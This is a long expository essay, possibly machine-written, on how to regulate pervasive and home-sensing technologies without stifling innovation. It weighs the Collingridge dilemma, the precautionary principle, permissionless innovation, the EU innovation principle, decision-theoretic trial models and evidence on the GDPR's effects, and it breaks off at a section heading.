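# Regulating Pervasive and Sensing Technologies Without Stifling Innovation

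## What pervasive sensing is and why it is hard to regulate

Pervasive technology, also known as ubiquitous computing, is computing built into everyday objects and places, so that people come into contact with it without deciding to use it. Examples include a motion detector on a bedroom ceiling, a camera in a pair of glasses, and a radio tag in a coat. The main difference from an ordinary computer is that people sit down to use a computer, but need only walk into a room to come into contact with its sensors.

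The idea comes from Mark Weiser, a computer scientist at the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center who coined the term "ubiquitous computing" in 1988. In *The Computer for the 21st Century* (1991), he argued that the most profound technologies are the ones that disappear. His main example was writing, which people absorb from street signs and sweet wrappers without noticing that they are reading. Another was the electric motor. A factory around 1900 had a single engine that drove all its machines through shafts and pulleys, while a typical car in 1991 had 22 motors that its driver had no reason to think about. Weiser expected computers to become just as unnoticeable, with hundreds in every room. Staff in some research laboratories already wore badges that broadcast their identity to receivers around the building, so that doors opened for the right person and receptionists knew where everyone was.

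By "disappear" Weiser meant mainly that people stop noticing what they have learned to use well. For regulation, the literal meaning matters at least as much, because people cannot object to a device they do not know is there. Weiser thought privacy was perhaps the key social issue, and warned that a single rogue device could record everything that happened in a room. He also thought that cryptography, if engineers designed it in from the start, could leave people with more privacy than before. But while encryption keeps outsiders away from the data, it does not limit what the intended recipient does with them, as Langheinrich points out in *Privacy in Ubiquitous Computing*.

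Other names for the same vision soon followed. Gow (2005), in *Privacy and Ubiquitous Network Societies*, credits IBM with "pervasive computing", while Philips and the European Union preferred "ambient intelligence". In *Pervasive Computing*, law professor Kang and architecture professor Cuff (2005) describe an internet that becomes ubiquitous, embedded and animated, which is probably the most useful definition for legal purposes. "Animated" means that the surroundings can sense something, process it and respond without human intervention.

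### From a motion sensor to a decision

Suppose someone installs a motion sensor in a bedroom to switch on a lamp. The sensor records the time and one of two values, "active" or "inactive". It does not record images or sound, and it does not identify who is in the room.

The readings can leave the house. In *PFirewall*, Chi, Zeng and colleagues (2021) connected five devices, including a motion sensor, to SmartThings, Samsung's home automation platform. They installed no automation apps and moved about near the devices. The platform's cloud servers still kept receiving motion, temperature and other readings, because such devices send everything they register and the platform filters it afterward. The owner had little choice beyond whether to connect a device.

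The researchers inferred sleep from these readings with one rule: motion in the bedroom, then no motion in any other room, then more than ten minutes without motion in the bedroom. In both of the homes where they tried it, the rule detected every period of sleep (a recall of 1.0). But recall doesn't measure false alarms, and a person reading quietly in bed would presumably satisfy the rule too. *Foundation Models Defining A New Era In Sensor-based Human Activity Recognition* (2026), a survey of the field, lists this as one of the basic difficulties of home sensing, since the same pattern of readings can correspond to different activities. Chi and colleagues then placed a filter between the sensors and the platform, which passed on only the readings that an automation needed. Recall for sleep fell to zero in both homes. The lamps still came on, roughly half a second later than before, so the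 platform had no technical need for most of the data it had been collecting.

Newer software can interpret behavior over more than a single night. Hu, Chen and Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Graph-Guided Temporal Behavior Interpretation with a Local LLM Agent*, used a very small language model, running inside the home, to describe in words how a resident's routine was changing. They collected 48 days of presence data from one person's living space and kept the last 26 for testing. When the model received five days of data at a time and a structured summary of the trends, its reading of the trend matched a reference, based mainly on people's knowledge of the context, in 82% of cases. Without the summary, it matched in 27% of cases, and with only one day of data it matched in under 7%, even with the summary. The test was tiny. Local processing does protect privacy, as the paper says, but it also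 means that producing a written account of someone's habits no longer requires a large company's servers.

The last step is to make a decision based on the inference. Medway Council in south-east England uses sensors without cameras or microphones to follow the movement, sleep and bathroom use of people who receive care at home. According to the BBC's *AI sensors help hundreds live independently at home*, the council's deputy leader said the data had shown that some people could no longer live alone, and had reassured other families that a relative was safe. RAND, a policy research organisation, also found that home sensors can pick up night-time waking as an early sign of worsening health and can support care planning, though privacy concerns put some people off. The kind of reading that switches on a lamp can therefore also help determine where someone lives, and any mistake in the inference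 carries over into that decision.

### Why ordinary law struggles

Privacy law mostly assumes that an organisation collects recognisably personal information, and that it can inform the person concerned and, if necessary, ask for their consent. Pervasive sensing makes each of these assumptions less reliable.

Consent is the most obvious difficulty. A bystander is someone whose data a device captures although they neither own the device nor agreed to its use. A woman who receives care may accept a sensor in her hallway, but her daughter, her neighbour and the plumber walk past it as well. Langheinrich traces the problem to the Kodak camera of the 1880s. Until then, people usually had to sit still in a studio for a portrait, so the photographer needed their cooperation. With roll film, anyone could photograph a stranger in the street. The resulting newspaper pictures prompted two American lawyers,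 Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, to publish their defence of a "right to be let alone" in 1890.

A sensor is harder to regulate than a handheld camera because it runs all day without an operator. Asking every passer-by for consent is impractical, and refusing would often mean staying away from a street, a job or a friend's house. Honouring a refusal is also difficult, because a camera has to recognise a person before it can ignore them. Langheinrich imagines a smart kitchen whose owner lets an insurer check its contents from time to time. After several months in which the owner has a number of visitors, the insurer doubles the premium because it no longer considers the home a single-person household. The owner had agreed to the checks, but the visitors whose presence led to the increase had not.

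Another difficulty is that harmless data can reveal sensitive facts. *PDS* (2020) shows what an eavesdropper could work out from sensor activity in the home of an older woman. There was no movement in the kitchen before eight in the morning, so she probably had breakfast after that. She had dinner between five and seven. She left the house for more than an hour only once in the period, which a burglar could find useful to know. An observer may not even need the sensor readings. *A Smart Home is No Castle* (2017) reports a laboratory test of a bedside sleep monitor in which researchers looked only at how fast the device sent and received data. The rate peaked when the user went to bed at 12:30, got up briefly at 6:30 and rose at 9:15. Recordings from other nights had similar peaks. A laboratory test of one device is little evidence of how common such leaks are, but it shows that encrypting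 the content is not always enough to prevent them.

This matters most in health. *Indoor Mobility Patterns Measured by PIR Sensors* describes passive infrared sensors, the usual kind of motion detector, as privacy-preserving, then reviews research that uses them to monitor dementia and identify the risk of depression. Both descriptions are fair, because the sensors capture no images but their data may still lead to a diagnosis. This complicates any law that sorts data by kind. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law since 2018, gives extra protection to health data, so someone has to decide when a log of hallway movements counts as health data.

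Pervasive sensing is also hard to regulate because devices can reveal more together than separately. Weiser praised this interaction between devices as the source of ubiquitous computing's power. In his laboratory, combining badge data on who was in a room with the files open on the display produced an automatic diary of who had met whom and about what. The sleep rule of Chi and colleagues also combines sensors. A lack of movement in the bedroom could mean that it is empty, but if there is no activity in the other rooms either, this suggests that somebody is asleep there. Langheinrich borrows two terms for the resulting problems from the legal scholar Daniel Solove. Aggregation is the linking of sources that a person would rather keep apart, and secondary use is the use of data for a purpose other than the agreed one. A regulator who inspected the devices one at a time could approve them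 all and still miss the tracking, and it would be far from clear which of the manufacturers, platforms or landlords should answer for it.

### The Collingridge dilemma

If the harm lies in combinations and later uses, regulators who wait for it to appear may find the technology hard to control. The British scholar David Collingridge described this problem in 1980. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* quotes his formulation: while a technology is young and easy to control, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify controlling it, and by the time those consequences are apparent, control has become slow and expensive. The later difficulty comes from entrenchment, since by then companies have invested, users have changed their habits and both will resist a change. For example, a council that has reorganised its home care around sensors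 would have to find carers before it could switch the sensors off.

In 2005, Kang and Cuff doubted that anyone would weigh the drawbacks of pervasive computing in time, because research takes place in many separate laboratories, adoption is piecemeal, the savings are obvious and the devices are hard to see. Unlike building a nuclear power station, adopting pervasive computing involves no single moment when a society decides to go ahead.

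Collingridge wanted to keep technology under control by making decisions that are easy to reverse, rather than by relying on better forecasts. He advised keeping several technical options open, preferring those with low fixed costs, and favouring systems in which people can discover and repair mistakes quickly. Genus and Stirling find this advice undervalued, but they note that Collingridge never explained how to determine who counts as affected by a technology, or how those people could gain real influence over it. These two questions make up most of the problem for bystanders.

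The dilemma can also be overstated. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, argues that experience since the 1970s refutes its extreme form. Industrial democracies cleaned up a good deal of pollution and made flying extremely safe. They succeeded where a new technology did its damage through a familiar physical mechanism, or where a limited number of competent operators could build precautions into equipment and routine. Control has been harder for capabilities that are diffuse and poorly defined, and for risks that depend on how people respond to an innovation. The article is mainly about environmental and safety risks, so applying it to sensors is an extrapolation, but a modest one, since sensors have millions of owners and produce no pollutant for regulators to measure. But early ignorance about a technology's effects is less complete than Collingridge's wording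 suggests. Anyone who knew what a motion sensor registers could have predicted that it would reveal when people sleep, though not easily which insurers, employers or councils would come to rely on it.

### Four rounds of one dispute

The debate over how to regulate pervasive sensing has recurred about once a decade, and more often lately. It began with radio-frequency identification tags, small chips that transmit a unique number to a nearby reader. Kang and Cuff record that Wal-Mart told its hundred largest suppliers to tag their cartons and pallets by the end of 2004, and that a school in Buffalo, New York, made children wear tags around their necks. Gow cites a survey in which most British respondents had serious privacy concerns about the tags, though many also expected lower prices and more convenience.

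The next debate was about the Internet of Things, meaning everyday objects with a network connection. The US Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, held a workshop on it in November 2013. Before the workshop, the agency's chairwoman had condemned collecting data just in case they proved useful, while another commissioner had urged regulators to be humble and look to existing law first. Commentators framed the disagreement as the precautionary principle against permissionless innovation.

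That same year Google supplied its first outside customers with Glass, a head-worn display with a camera. Some bars and restaurants banned it, and Google stopped selling it to consumers in early 2015. AI glasses combine cameras and microphones with an AI assistant in frames that look like ordinary spectacles. By 2026 they had become the subject of a new dispute over whether existing law is enough.

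### To study, to test, to sell

"Innovation" covers at least three freedoms: to study a technology, to test it on the public and to sell it. People on both sides of these disputes talk about them as one activity.

Weiser's colleagues exercised the freedom to study when they tried out wall-sized displays on themselves. So did Hu and colleagues in their work with 48 days of data from one living space. Such studies involve few people, whom the researchers can usually ask for consent, and they produce the early knowledge that Collingridge complained was missing. *Social Control of Technological Risks* also counts the risks of scientific research among those that societies have managed relatively well, unlike many risks of technology already in use.

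Medway is one of several councils trialling sensors in people's homes. These trials can show things that laboratory tests cannot, such as whether carers act on the alerts. But they also expose visitors who never volunteered to the sensors, and their results may already affect whether someone can go on living at home. Once a product is on sale, every buyer exposes more bystanders, and every year of sales makes the technology more established and harder to control, which is the later half of Collingridge's dilemma.

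A rule can greatly restrict one of these freedoms while having little effect on another. A ban on selling glasses that identify strangers would still allow a laboratory to study face recognition with volunteers. Requiring consent from everyone recorded would also have little effect on that laboratory, but it would make a trial on a busy street almost impossible.

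## Who must prove what before a technology is used

Before anyone tests or sells a sensing device, lawmakers can demand evidence from its developer that it is safe, or evidence from its critics that it is dangerous. The side that must provide the evidence carries the burden of proof, and it loses if nobody can prove anything. The choice of side therefore matters most when evidence is scarce, as it usually is when a pervasive technology is new. At this early stage of Collingridge's dilemma, neither a manufacturer nor a privacy group can show how insurers will use the device's data in ten years.

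### Weak and strong precaution

The precautionary principle is the rule that serious possible harm can justify restrictions before anyone has proved the harm. It comes from environmental law, and its best-known wording is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration. At a United Nations conference in 1992, governments agreed in that declaration that a "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation when there are threats of serious or irreversible damage.

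This weak form of the principle removes one excuse for inaction, but only if the threat is serious or irreversible and the remedy is cost-effective. A government that studied a suspected risk and found every remedy too expensive would still comply with it.

In its strong form, the precautionary principle requires developers to prove that a product is safe before anyone may use it, as with medicines. In *The Precautionary Principle*, Hathcock (2000) wrote that regulators were demanding the impossible when they required this proof for new food ingredients. Hathcock worked for an industry body, but the logical point is sound, since a study that finds no harm does not prove that there is none. Regulators of medicines avoid this problem by deciding in advance which trials are enough. Nobody has agreed on an equivalent for camera glasses, so a manufacturer who had to prove them safe would not know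 when the proof was complete.

The fullest official account of the principle is the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000), which falls between the two forms. Before invoking the principle, officials must identify a potentially dangerous effect and have scientists evaluate it as completely as possible. The principle applies only if that evaluation leaves the risk too uncertain to determine. The government then makes a political decision about whether to ban the product, fund research, warn the public or do nothing. Any measure must be proportionate, consistent with earlier measures and based on a comparison of the consequences of acting and of not acting, and it may not aim at zero risk. It is also provisional and lasts as long as the science remains inconclusive and the risk unacceptable, so it need not have a fixed end date.

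The European Commission rejected a general rule that producers must prove a product safe before it is used. European law does treat medicines, pesticides and food additives as hazardous until the manufacturer has done the scientific work, and until then officials may authorise them only for testing. For other products, consumers and their associations must usually demonstrate the danger, according to EUR-Lex's official summary, *The precautionary principle*. The Commission would shift the burden of proof to the producer only case by case.

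It is also doubtful how far this principle covers sensors. The communication is about the environment and the health of people, animals and plants, and does not mention privacy. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), an article on international law, describes how the principle has spread to public health and to dangerous technologies in general, but it focuses on a threat to human existence from AI, which is a very different risk from that of a motion detector in a hallway.

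The risk assessment method is also hard to apply to sensors. The Commission divides an assessment into identifying the hazard, characterising it, estimating people's exposure and combining the results. An engineer could list what a sensor can reveal and count who walks past it. Characterising the hazard is much harder, because a record of someone's movements has no toxic dose, and the damage depends on what an employer or insurer later does with it. The case for applying precaution to pervasive sensing therefore rests mostly on analogy, although data protection law imposes some duties of its own before use.

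### The case for allowing first

The opposite default is permissionless innovation, the rule that new technology is allowed and people deal with problems as they appear. Its main advocate is Adam Thierer, who was a researcher at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented institute at George Mason University. In *Permissionless Innovation*, Thierer (2014) asks whether the creators of a technology must seek officials' approval before they develop and deploy it, which he calls the permission question. He thinks they should not have to unless someone makes a compelling case that the invention will cause serious harm.

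Much of Thierer's argument is that people learn what a technology is good for by using it and making mistakes. His main example is the Internet, on which commercial activity was illegal until 1989. A 1982 MIT handbook warned students that sending email for profit over ARPAnet, the Internet's predecessor, could get MIT into serious trouble with government agencies. Thierer thinks the officials behind the rule probably meant well but could not imagine what they were preventing. Search engines and online shops appeared only after the restrictions ended, so hardly anyone could have noticed before then that they were missing.

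The example shows convincingly that officials can fail to foresee benefits. It is less relevant to bystanders, because the people who first went online chose to. It is also a single success, picked in hindsight.

Thierer's second argument is that worst-case scenarios are a poor guide to policy. Nearly any invention could lead to some imaginable disaster, and a government that legislates against all of them will also prevent the best outcomes, leaving people with fewer services and slower growth. He adds that people adapt by developing new manners and coping strategies, and that what alarmed them at first becomes ordinary. Thierer (2014), in *The Internet of Things and Wearable Technology*, applies this to sensors and uses the rise of public photography as a case study. But the history of the Kodak camera only partly supports him. People got used to the camera, but a new body of privacy law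 also developed, so adaptation may include regulation.

For the problems that remain, Thierer prefers remedies that come afterwards or need no new law: education, social pressure, industry standards, action by the Federal Trade Commission and, above all, torts, meaning civil claims by people who have suffered harm. He accepts that some privacy and security concerns about sensors are legitimate, but he would allow preventive restrictions only on "clear evidence of direct risk to health or property". Most of what bystanders fear from a sensor, such as a record of when they come and go, damages neither their health nor their property, so his rule would hardly ever restrict one in advance. Suing afterwards also requires knowing about the recording, and a plumber who walks past a hallway sensor probably doesn't know about it.

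Thierer's later writing is less absolute. *Does Permissionless Innovation Even Mean Anything* (2017) concedes that precaution comes in many varieties and is not always as rigid as its critics suggest. In *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), he compares the two defaults to a red and a green light and acknowledges many hybrids between them. He has also taken up "soft law" (informal standards without legal force) as a way to reconcile the two camps. The Mercatus Center's *Soft Law*, a summary of this idea, notes that supporters of "responsible innovation" want people other than a product's direct consumers, such as bystanders, to have a say.

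### The case for acting early

Scott Peppet, a law professor at the University of Colorado, presented his ideas at a 2013 Federal Trade Commission workshop that Thierer cites as a sign of growing pressure to regulate. Both start from a forecast by the consultancy McKinsey that connected devices could be worth $2.7 trillion to $6.2 trillion a year, but they disagree about whether people will learn what they need to know through ordinary use.

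*Regulating the Internet of Things* (Peppet, 2014) begins with the Breathometer, a 49-dollar sensor that Peppet bought for his research. It plugged into a phone and estimated blood alcohol from the user's breath. Its seventeen-page manual contained no privacy policy, and none appeared when he installed the app or opened an account, so a buyer could use the device for years without learning how the company handled the results. Peppet had to scroll to the bottom of the company's website to learn that it kept his results indefinitely, that he could not delete them, and that the company might disclose them in court proceedings or use them for advertising.

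Peppet's more general point rests on "sensor fusion", the combining of sensor readings, which Chi and colleagues also used to detect sleep. A fitness tracker's separate measurements of heart rate and breathing can be combined to reveal when its wearer exercises. They can also reveal the use of cocaine, heroin, tobacco or alcohol, because each leaves a distinctive pattern. Driving data might similarly indicate whether someone is a good credit risk.

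Such hidden inferences are a serious objection to learning by experience. A person who burns a hand on a badly designed kettle knows what happened and can warn others, but a person who is refused a mortgage because of driving data may never discover the reason, in which case neither they nor the public can learn from it.

He also describes how far the law can fall behind technology. When he wrote, roughly 90% of American cars contained a "black box" that recorded speed, braking and seat-belt use. The federal regulator had left the states to decide who owned the data, and only thirteen had addressed the question. Four barred insurers from demanding access as a condition of settling a claim. The recorders had become nearly universal before most legislatures acted, much as Collingridge would have predicted, but they also helped to convict dangerous drivers and improve safety.

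Yet Peppet does not ask developers to prove that their devices are safe. His four proposed steps, which he calls messy and imperfect, would restrict certain uses of sensor data, widen the legal definition of personally identifiable information, extend the duty to report data breaches and improve what companies tell their customers. He wants lawmakers to act soon because he expects regulation to become politically harder with time. Under his proposals the Breathometer could have gone on sale without a permit, as it could under Thierer's, but Peppet would have limited in advance what an employer or insurer could do with the readings.

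Rosner and Bakir, who compare the two philosophies in the white paper *Governing Philosophies in Technology Policy* (2021), think that such intermediate positions have trouble getting a hearing. According to a summary, the Emotional AI Lab's *Hostile Discourse in AI Governing Philosophies*, they found that some policymakers in the United States and Britain portray precaution as little better than luddism, or hostility to machines in general. They recommend that officials use the language of precaution openly, to express more nuanced positions and to acknowledge that innovation is not always beneficial. They cite the European Union's draft AI law as evidence that innovation and precaution can coexist. The draft proposed to ban a few practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and to leave many other systems to voluntary codes of conduct and transparency duties.

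Their complaint about Thierer's definition is fair. He describes precaution as the belief that developers must prove their inventions will cause no harm to anyone, or even to cultural norms. The Commission's communication contains no such requirement. But the summary also misdescribes permissionless innovation when it says that the approach presents regulation as the enemy of innovation, since Thierer supports civil liability and targeted enforcement. The strong form of precaution also exists in practice. Shortly before Thierer's book appeared, the US Food and Drug Administration ordered the company 23andMe to stop marketing its 99-dollar genetic test.

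Another criticism concerns who decides. Thierer devotes a chapter to saving progress from "the technocrats", by whom he means officials. *Technological Determinism and Permissionless Innovation as Technocratic Governing Mentalities* (Dotson, 2015) makes the same accusation against permissionless innovation, treating it as an obstacle to democratic control of technology. This criticism has some force for bystanders, because permissionless innovation leaves the decision to the manufacturer and its customers, while prior approval leaves it to officials whom bystanders can at least vote against indirectly.

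More recent writers on AI reject the idea that regulation and innovation are opposed. Eguiluz and Laukyte (2025) argue in a position paper, *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, that good regulation is the foundation of innovation because it creates legal certainty and consumer trust. Whether it does so in practice has to be measured. Herbosch (2026), in a law review article, finds that both sweeping ethical rules and a hands-off policy defeat their own aims, and proposes narrow procedural duties such as thorough documentation and clear accountability. Such duties may well cost less than a licence, but they don't settle who bears the burden of proof. If complete documentation still leaves the danger uncertain, somebody has to decide whether the product goes on sale.

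### Can precaution forbid everything?

The best-known philosophical objection to the strong precautionary principle comes from the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he argued that the principle forbids every course of action, because inaction and regulation also carry risks.

Home-care sensors like those in Medway illustrate the problem with requiring proof that a technology will cause no harm. Under this principle, the council may not install the sensors, because it cannot rule out that the data will mislead a social worker or leak to a burglar. If the same principle applies to leaving them out, the council may not do that either, because it cannot prove that no resident will lie undiscovered on the bathroom floor after a fall. The principle seems to give an answer only when people apply it to the new technology and forget to apply it to the alternative.

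Sunstein suspected that psychology explains why people neglect the benefits they would forgo by restricting a technology. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics*, a teaching resource, reports his explanation that people hate losses more than they enjoy gains of the same size, so they concentrate on what the technology might take from them. The OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition* also acknowledges critics' view that the principle has a "paralysing effect" on decisions.

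Defenders can reply by restricting the principle to serious or irreversible harm, as the Rio Declaration does. This excludes minor risks, and in many cases only one option still carries a danger large enough to count. Sunstein himself accepted a version of precaution for catastrophes. But the restriction does not always help. In the Medway example, an undiscovered fall can kill, so the restricted principle could still forbid both options.

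The meaning of "irreversible" is also less clear for data than for an extinct species. A company can delete a recording but not the copies that others have made, and a person whose facial measurements leak cannot change them like a password. But much sensor data loses its value quickly, so last year's log of kitchen movements would be of little use to a burglar.

Where both options carry grave risks, regulators seem to have no alternative to comparing them. *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025) makes this comparison explicit. A regulator can mistakenly block a harmless innovation or let through a harmful one. Kaivanto argues that precaution and its supposed opposite, in their weak forms, both require the regulator to count the full expected loss from each mistake, so they do not contradict each other. Blocking a technology is justified only when the expected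 loss from wrongly allowing it is large enough relative to the expected loss from wrongly blocking it. This is persuasive, but it moves the dispute to the estimates. Companies usually know a good deal about the revenue they would lose through a ban, while bystanders have no comparable figure for what they would lose without one.

### Europe's innovation principle

The European Union's innovation principle is the "supposed opposite" in this argument. According to the European Commission's *Ensuring EU legislation supports innovation*, officials who prepare and implement legislation must consider its effects on innovation while upholding European standards. They are supposed to consult innovative companies, estimate the effects of each option, and look for flexible designs, such as rules that prescribe a result and leave the method open.

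In *Assessment of the State of Play of the Innovation Principle*, a study for the European Commission, Renda, Dell'Aquila and colleagues (2026) trace the principle to letters that a group of chief executives sent to two successive Commission presidents in 2013 and 2014. The executives complained that precaution too often prevailed over innovation. The Commission eventually took a milder step, adding a section on research and innovation, now called Tool #22, to the handbook its staff use to assess the likely effects of proposed laws. Renda and colleagues stress that the purpose was to design better rules, and that the Commission has other instruments for cutting them.

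In practice the principle has had limited effect. Tool #22 is not mandatory, although the Commission says the principle "requires" attention to innovation. Renda and colleagues reviewed 219 impact assessments from 2020 to 2025 and found that only 40, or 18%, explicitly assessed effects on research and innovation. The Commission's internal scrutiny board had reported 35% for 2017 and 2018. The two figures come from different reviews, so the decline may be smaller than it appears, but applying the principle had not become routine. Experimental clauses, pilot schemes or sandboxes appeared in roughly 10 to 15% of the assessments.

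The innovation principle has no clear legal basis or widely accepted definition, as Renda and colleagues note, whereas Article 191(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union makes the precautionary principle a basis of environmental policy. A company that asked a court to annul a regulation for neglecting the innovation principle would therefore have little to rely on. In its *Comments to the European Commission Regarding the European Innovation Act* (2025), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, urged the Commission to make the innovation principle the guideline for all digital regulation. It also called for an Office of Innovation Review to advocate for innovation within the EU.

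Critics say this would turn a drafting aid into a counterweight to protections that, unlike it, have a basis in the treaties. For sensors, though, the imbalance between the precautionary and innovation principles is smaller than it looks, because the treaty's reference to precaution concerns the environment. Someone who wants to restrict facial recognition in shops would rely on data protection and fundamental rights, which would remain binding however the Commission treated innovation.

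The legal position may change. The European Commission's page *European Innovation Act* describes an early plan for the act that included an "innovation stress test" for legislation in preparation. *Boosting research and innovation in the EU*, a briefing for the European Parliament (Evroux and Esteves Fuinhas, 2026), reported that the Commission was considering basing the act on the treaty articles on the internal market and industrial policy. The Commission presented its proposal in September 2026, together with a separate one on regulatory sandboxes (ERA Portal Austria, 2026). Even if the act gave innovation a firmer place in lawmaking, it would rank below the treaties, so precaution would still formally outrank innovation in environmental matters.

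### What waiting can teach

Both sides appeal to learning. Thierer wants people to learn by using a technology, and the Commission wants precautionary measures to last until scientists know more. But neither a ban nor a product whose effects nobody can see produces knowledge by itself.

Suppose a device yields a benefit of 10 in each of two periods if everyone uses it. It has a 0.2 probability of being harmful, in which case releasing it to everyone causes a loss of 100 that withdrawing it later cannot undo. Releasing it to everyone immediately brings a total benefit of 20 and an expected loss of 0.2 × 100 = 20, so the expected net benefit is 0.

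The government could instead ban the device for the first period. If nobody learns anything during the ban, releasing the device in the second period would be worth 10 − 20 = −10, because the risk is the same but only one period of benefits remains. The government would therefore keep the ban, so this policy is also worth 0.

Now suppose that 5% of people use the device in the first period, and that this trial shows whether it is harmful. The trial yields a benefit of 0.5 and an expected loss of 1. There is a 0.8 probability that the device is safe and everyone can use it in the second period, which adds an expected benefit of 0.8 × 10 = 8. If it is harmful, the government takes it off the market. The expected total is 0.5 − 1 + 8 = 7.5. The trial alone has an expected net loss of 0.5, so all of its value comes from the better decision that follows.

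The result changes if people can reverse the harm. Suppose a harmful device causes a loss of 40 in a period of full use, and the loss stops as soon as the manufacturer withdraws the device. Full release is worth 10 − 8 = 2 in the first period. By the end of that period everyone knows whether the device is harmful, so the second period adds 8, for a total of 10. The trial is worth 0.5 − 0.4 + 8 = 8.1. Full release does better because a mistake does limited harm, and the trial makes 95% of people wait for a device that is probably safe.

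| Policy | Loss of 100, permanent | Loss of 40, ends on withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Full release now | 0 | 10 |
| Ban that teaches nothing | 0 | 2 |
| Trial on 5% that reveals the truth | 7.5 | 8.1 |
| Trial on 5% that reveals nothing | −0.5 | 2.1 |

The last row covers trials that reveal nothing. With permanent harm, such a trial is worth −0.5, because it exposes people to a risk without teaching the government anything. But a trial need not be very reliable to be worthwhile. Running one lowers the payoff by 0.5 and learning the truth can raise it by 8, so a one-in-sixteen chance of revealing the truth is enough to break even. The greater danger is that officials mistake an uninformative trial for a reassuring one. If they released the device to everyone because the trial had found nothing wrong, the result would be around −10.

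Enlarging a trial that already reveals the truth produces a loss of 0.1 for each additional percentage point of the population included when the harm is permanent, and a gain of 0.02 when it is reversible. A regulator who fears permanent harm should therefore use the smallest trial that is still informative.

All this assumes that the regulator knows the probability of harm, which is rarely true of a new technology. Decision theorists have rules for such cases. Under one of them, maximin, the regulator picks the option with the least bad worst outcome. In the example with permanent harm, the worst outcome is −80 for full release, −4.5 for the informative trial and 0 for the ban, so the regulator would choose the ban. This is essentially the worst-case reasoning that Thierer criticises. Under another rule, minimax regret, the regulator works out how far each option could fall short of the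 best choice in hindsight, and picks the one with the smallest maximum shortfall. Full release could fall short by 80, the ban by 20 and the trial by 9.5, so the regulator would choose the trial. A regulator who doesn't know the probability of harm can therefore take that uncertainty into account without banning every technology that might cause harm.

The example also includes only two possibilities, a safe device and one that does a known amount of damage. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, address outcomes that nobody has listed. They let a decision maker grade how far each outcome belongs on the list, rather than simply dividing outcomes into possible and impossible. They propose setting limits on how good or bad the unlisted remainder could be, without attaching a probability to it, and use the precautionary principle as an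 illustration. In their extended theory, a weighted version of maximin often violates conditions they consider reasonable, so they continue with expected welfare and minimax regret. The approach still needs someone to say how bad an unlisted outcome could be, which may be the hardest number to defend for a new kind of sensor.

Regulators can also learn gradually. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) presents an economic model in which a regulator caps the release of a technology and adjusts the cap as it becomes more or less optimistic about the technology's safety. In the model's worst case, evidence arrives in a way that leaves the regulator weakly optimistic, and a firm cap guards against this. The cap should change only when the regulator's belief about safety changes, and presumably not because a company has already built a factory.

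Who should have to prove what depends on whether people can reverse the harm and on what a trial can reveal, and sensing devices differ in both respects. If a motion sensor stores its readings in the home and deletes them after a day, an owner who finds it a nuisance can unplug it, and little remains. Harm from a camera that sends strangers' faces to a company's servers is harder to reverse.

A trial of a few months in fifty homes may show whether carers respond to alerts and whether visitors mind the sensors. It would probably not show what an insurer would do with data from five million homes, because no insurer has a reason to buy data from fifty. Kaivanto sees a similar limit for general-purpose AI models, where nobody can credibly identify the consequences of a wrong decision in advance. The same may well be true of glasses with a built-in AI assistant.

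The calculation also adds the benefits to buyers and the losses to bystanders as if they fell on the same people. A device with a total value of 7.5 could still leave every bystander worse off. Under Thierer's default, those bystanders must wait for evidence that they are badly placed to collect, while under strong precaution, manufacturers must provide evidence that only widespread use might produce. When the harm is permanent and a trial cannot detect it, full release and a ban each have a value of 0 in the example. They are equal only because the probability of harm is exactly 0.2. The ban is better if the probability is any higher, and full release is better if it is any lower.

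## What regulation has been measured to do to innovation

Kaivanto's comparison of the two possible mistakes requires an estimate of what people lose when a rule blocks a useful technology. Economists have tried to measure this, mostly for the GDPR, because it took effect on a single day, 25 May 2018, and applies to any company that handles the personal data of people in the EU. Their studies mostly count apps, investment deals and patents, and hardly any cover sensors. But a company that sells a camera or a voice assistant has the same duties under the GDPR as the app developers and start-ups in these studies.

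### How a rule can slow innovation or redirect it

Regulation can slow innovation most obviously through cost, since money a company spends on lawyers cannot go to engineers. It can also limit how companies use data. Under the GDPR, a company must state in advance why it collects personal data, so one that recorded hallway movements to switch on lamps cannot freely reuse the recordings to develop a fall detector. Approval procedures delay products and slow the trial and error that Thierer values. When companies cannot tell what a rule requires, they and their investors may wait, even if the rule later turns out to be mild.

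In *Innovation and the GDPR* (2026), a review of the economic research, Martin and von Grafenstein suspect that uncertainty and apparent prohibitions do more damage than small increases in cost. They mention economists at a European public institution who had to limit their automatic collection of prices from websites because it might accidentally pick up personal data from product reviews.

Regulation can also encourage innovation. If it creates the trust and legal certainty that Eguiluz and Laukyte expect, customers may be more willing to buy from unfamiliar companies, and companies may be more willing to invest. Restrictions on data also create demand for designs that need less of it, such as the filter that Chi and colleagues placed between home sensors and the platform.

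The best-known argument of this kind is the Porter hypothesis, which Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde set out in 1995. It holds that well-designed regulation prompts innovations that offset some or all of the cost of complying. For example, a company that has to list all the personal data it holds may discover it has been paying to store duplicates. *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?* (Tomić and Dragičević, 2026) distinguishes a weak version, in which regulation induces some innovation, from a strong version, in which companies also become more competitive. The weak version has some empirical support, but economists still dispute the strong one.

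There is little evidence on whether the GDPR has helped innovation in these ways. Martin and von Grafenstein found only one empirical study of whether the law had increased trust, and its result was negative. A new compliance software industry developed, but American firms dominate it. There are also signs that the law redirected innovation. Frey and Presidente, whose work they review, found that EU companies patented 1.6% more AI that needs little data and 1.5% less AI that needs a lot. These changes are small, and the companies' total AI patenting fell by 1.1%.

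### Why a fixed cost favours large companies

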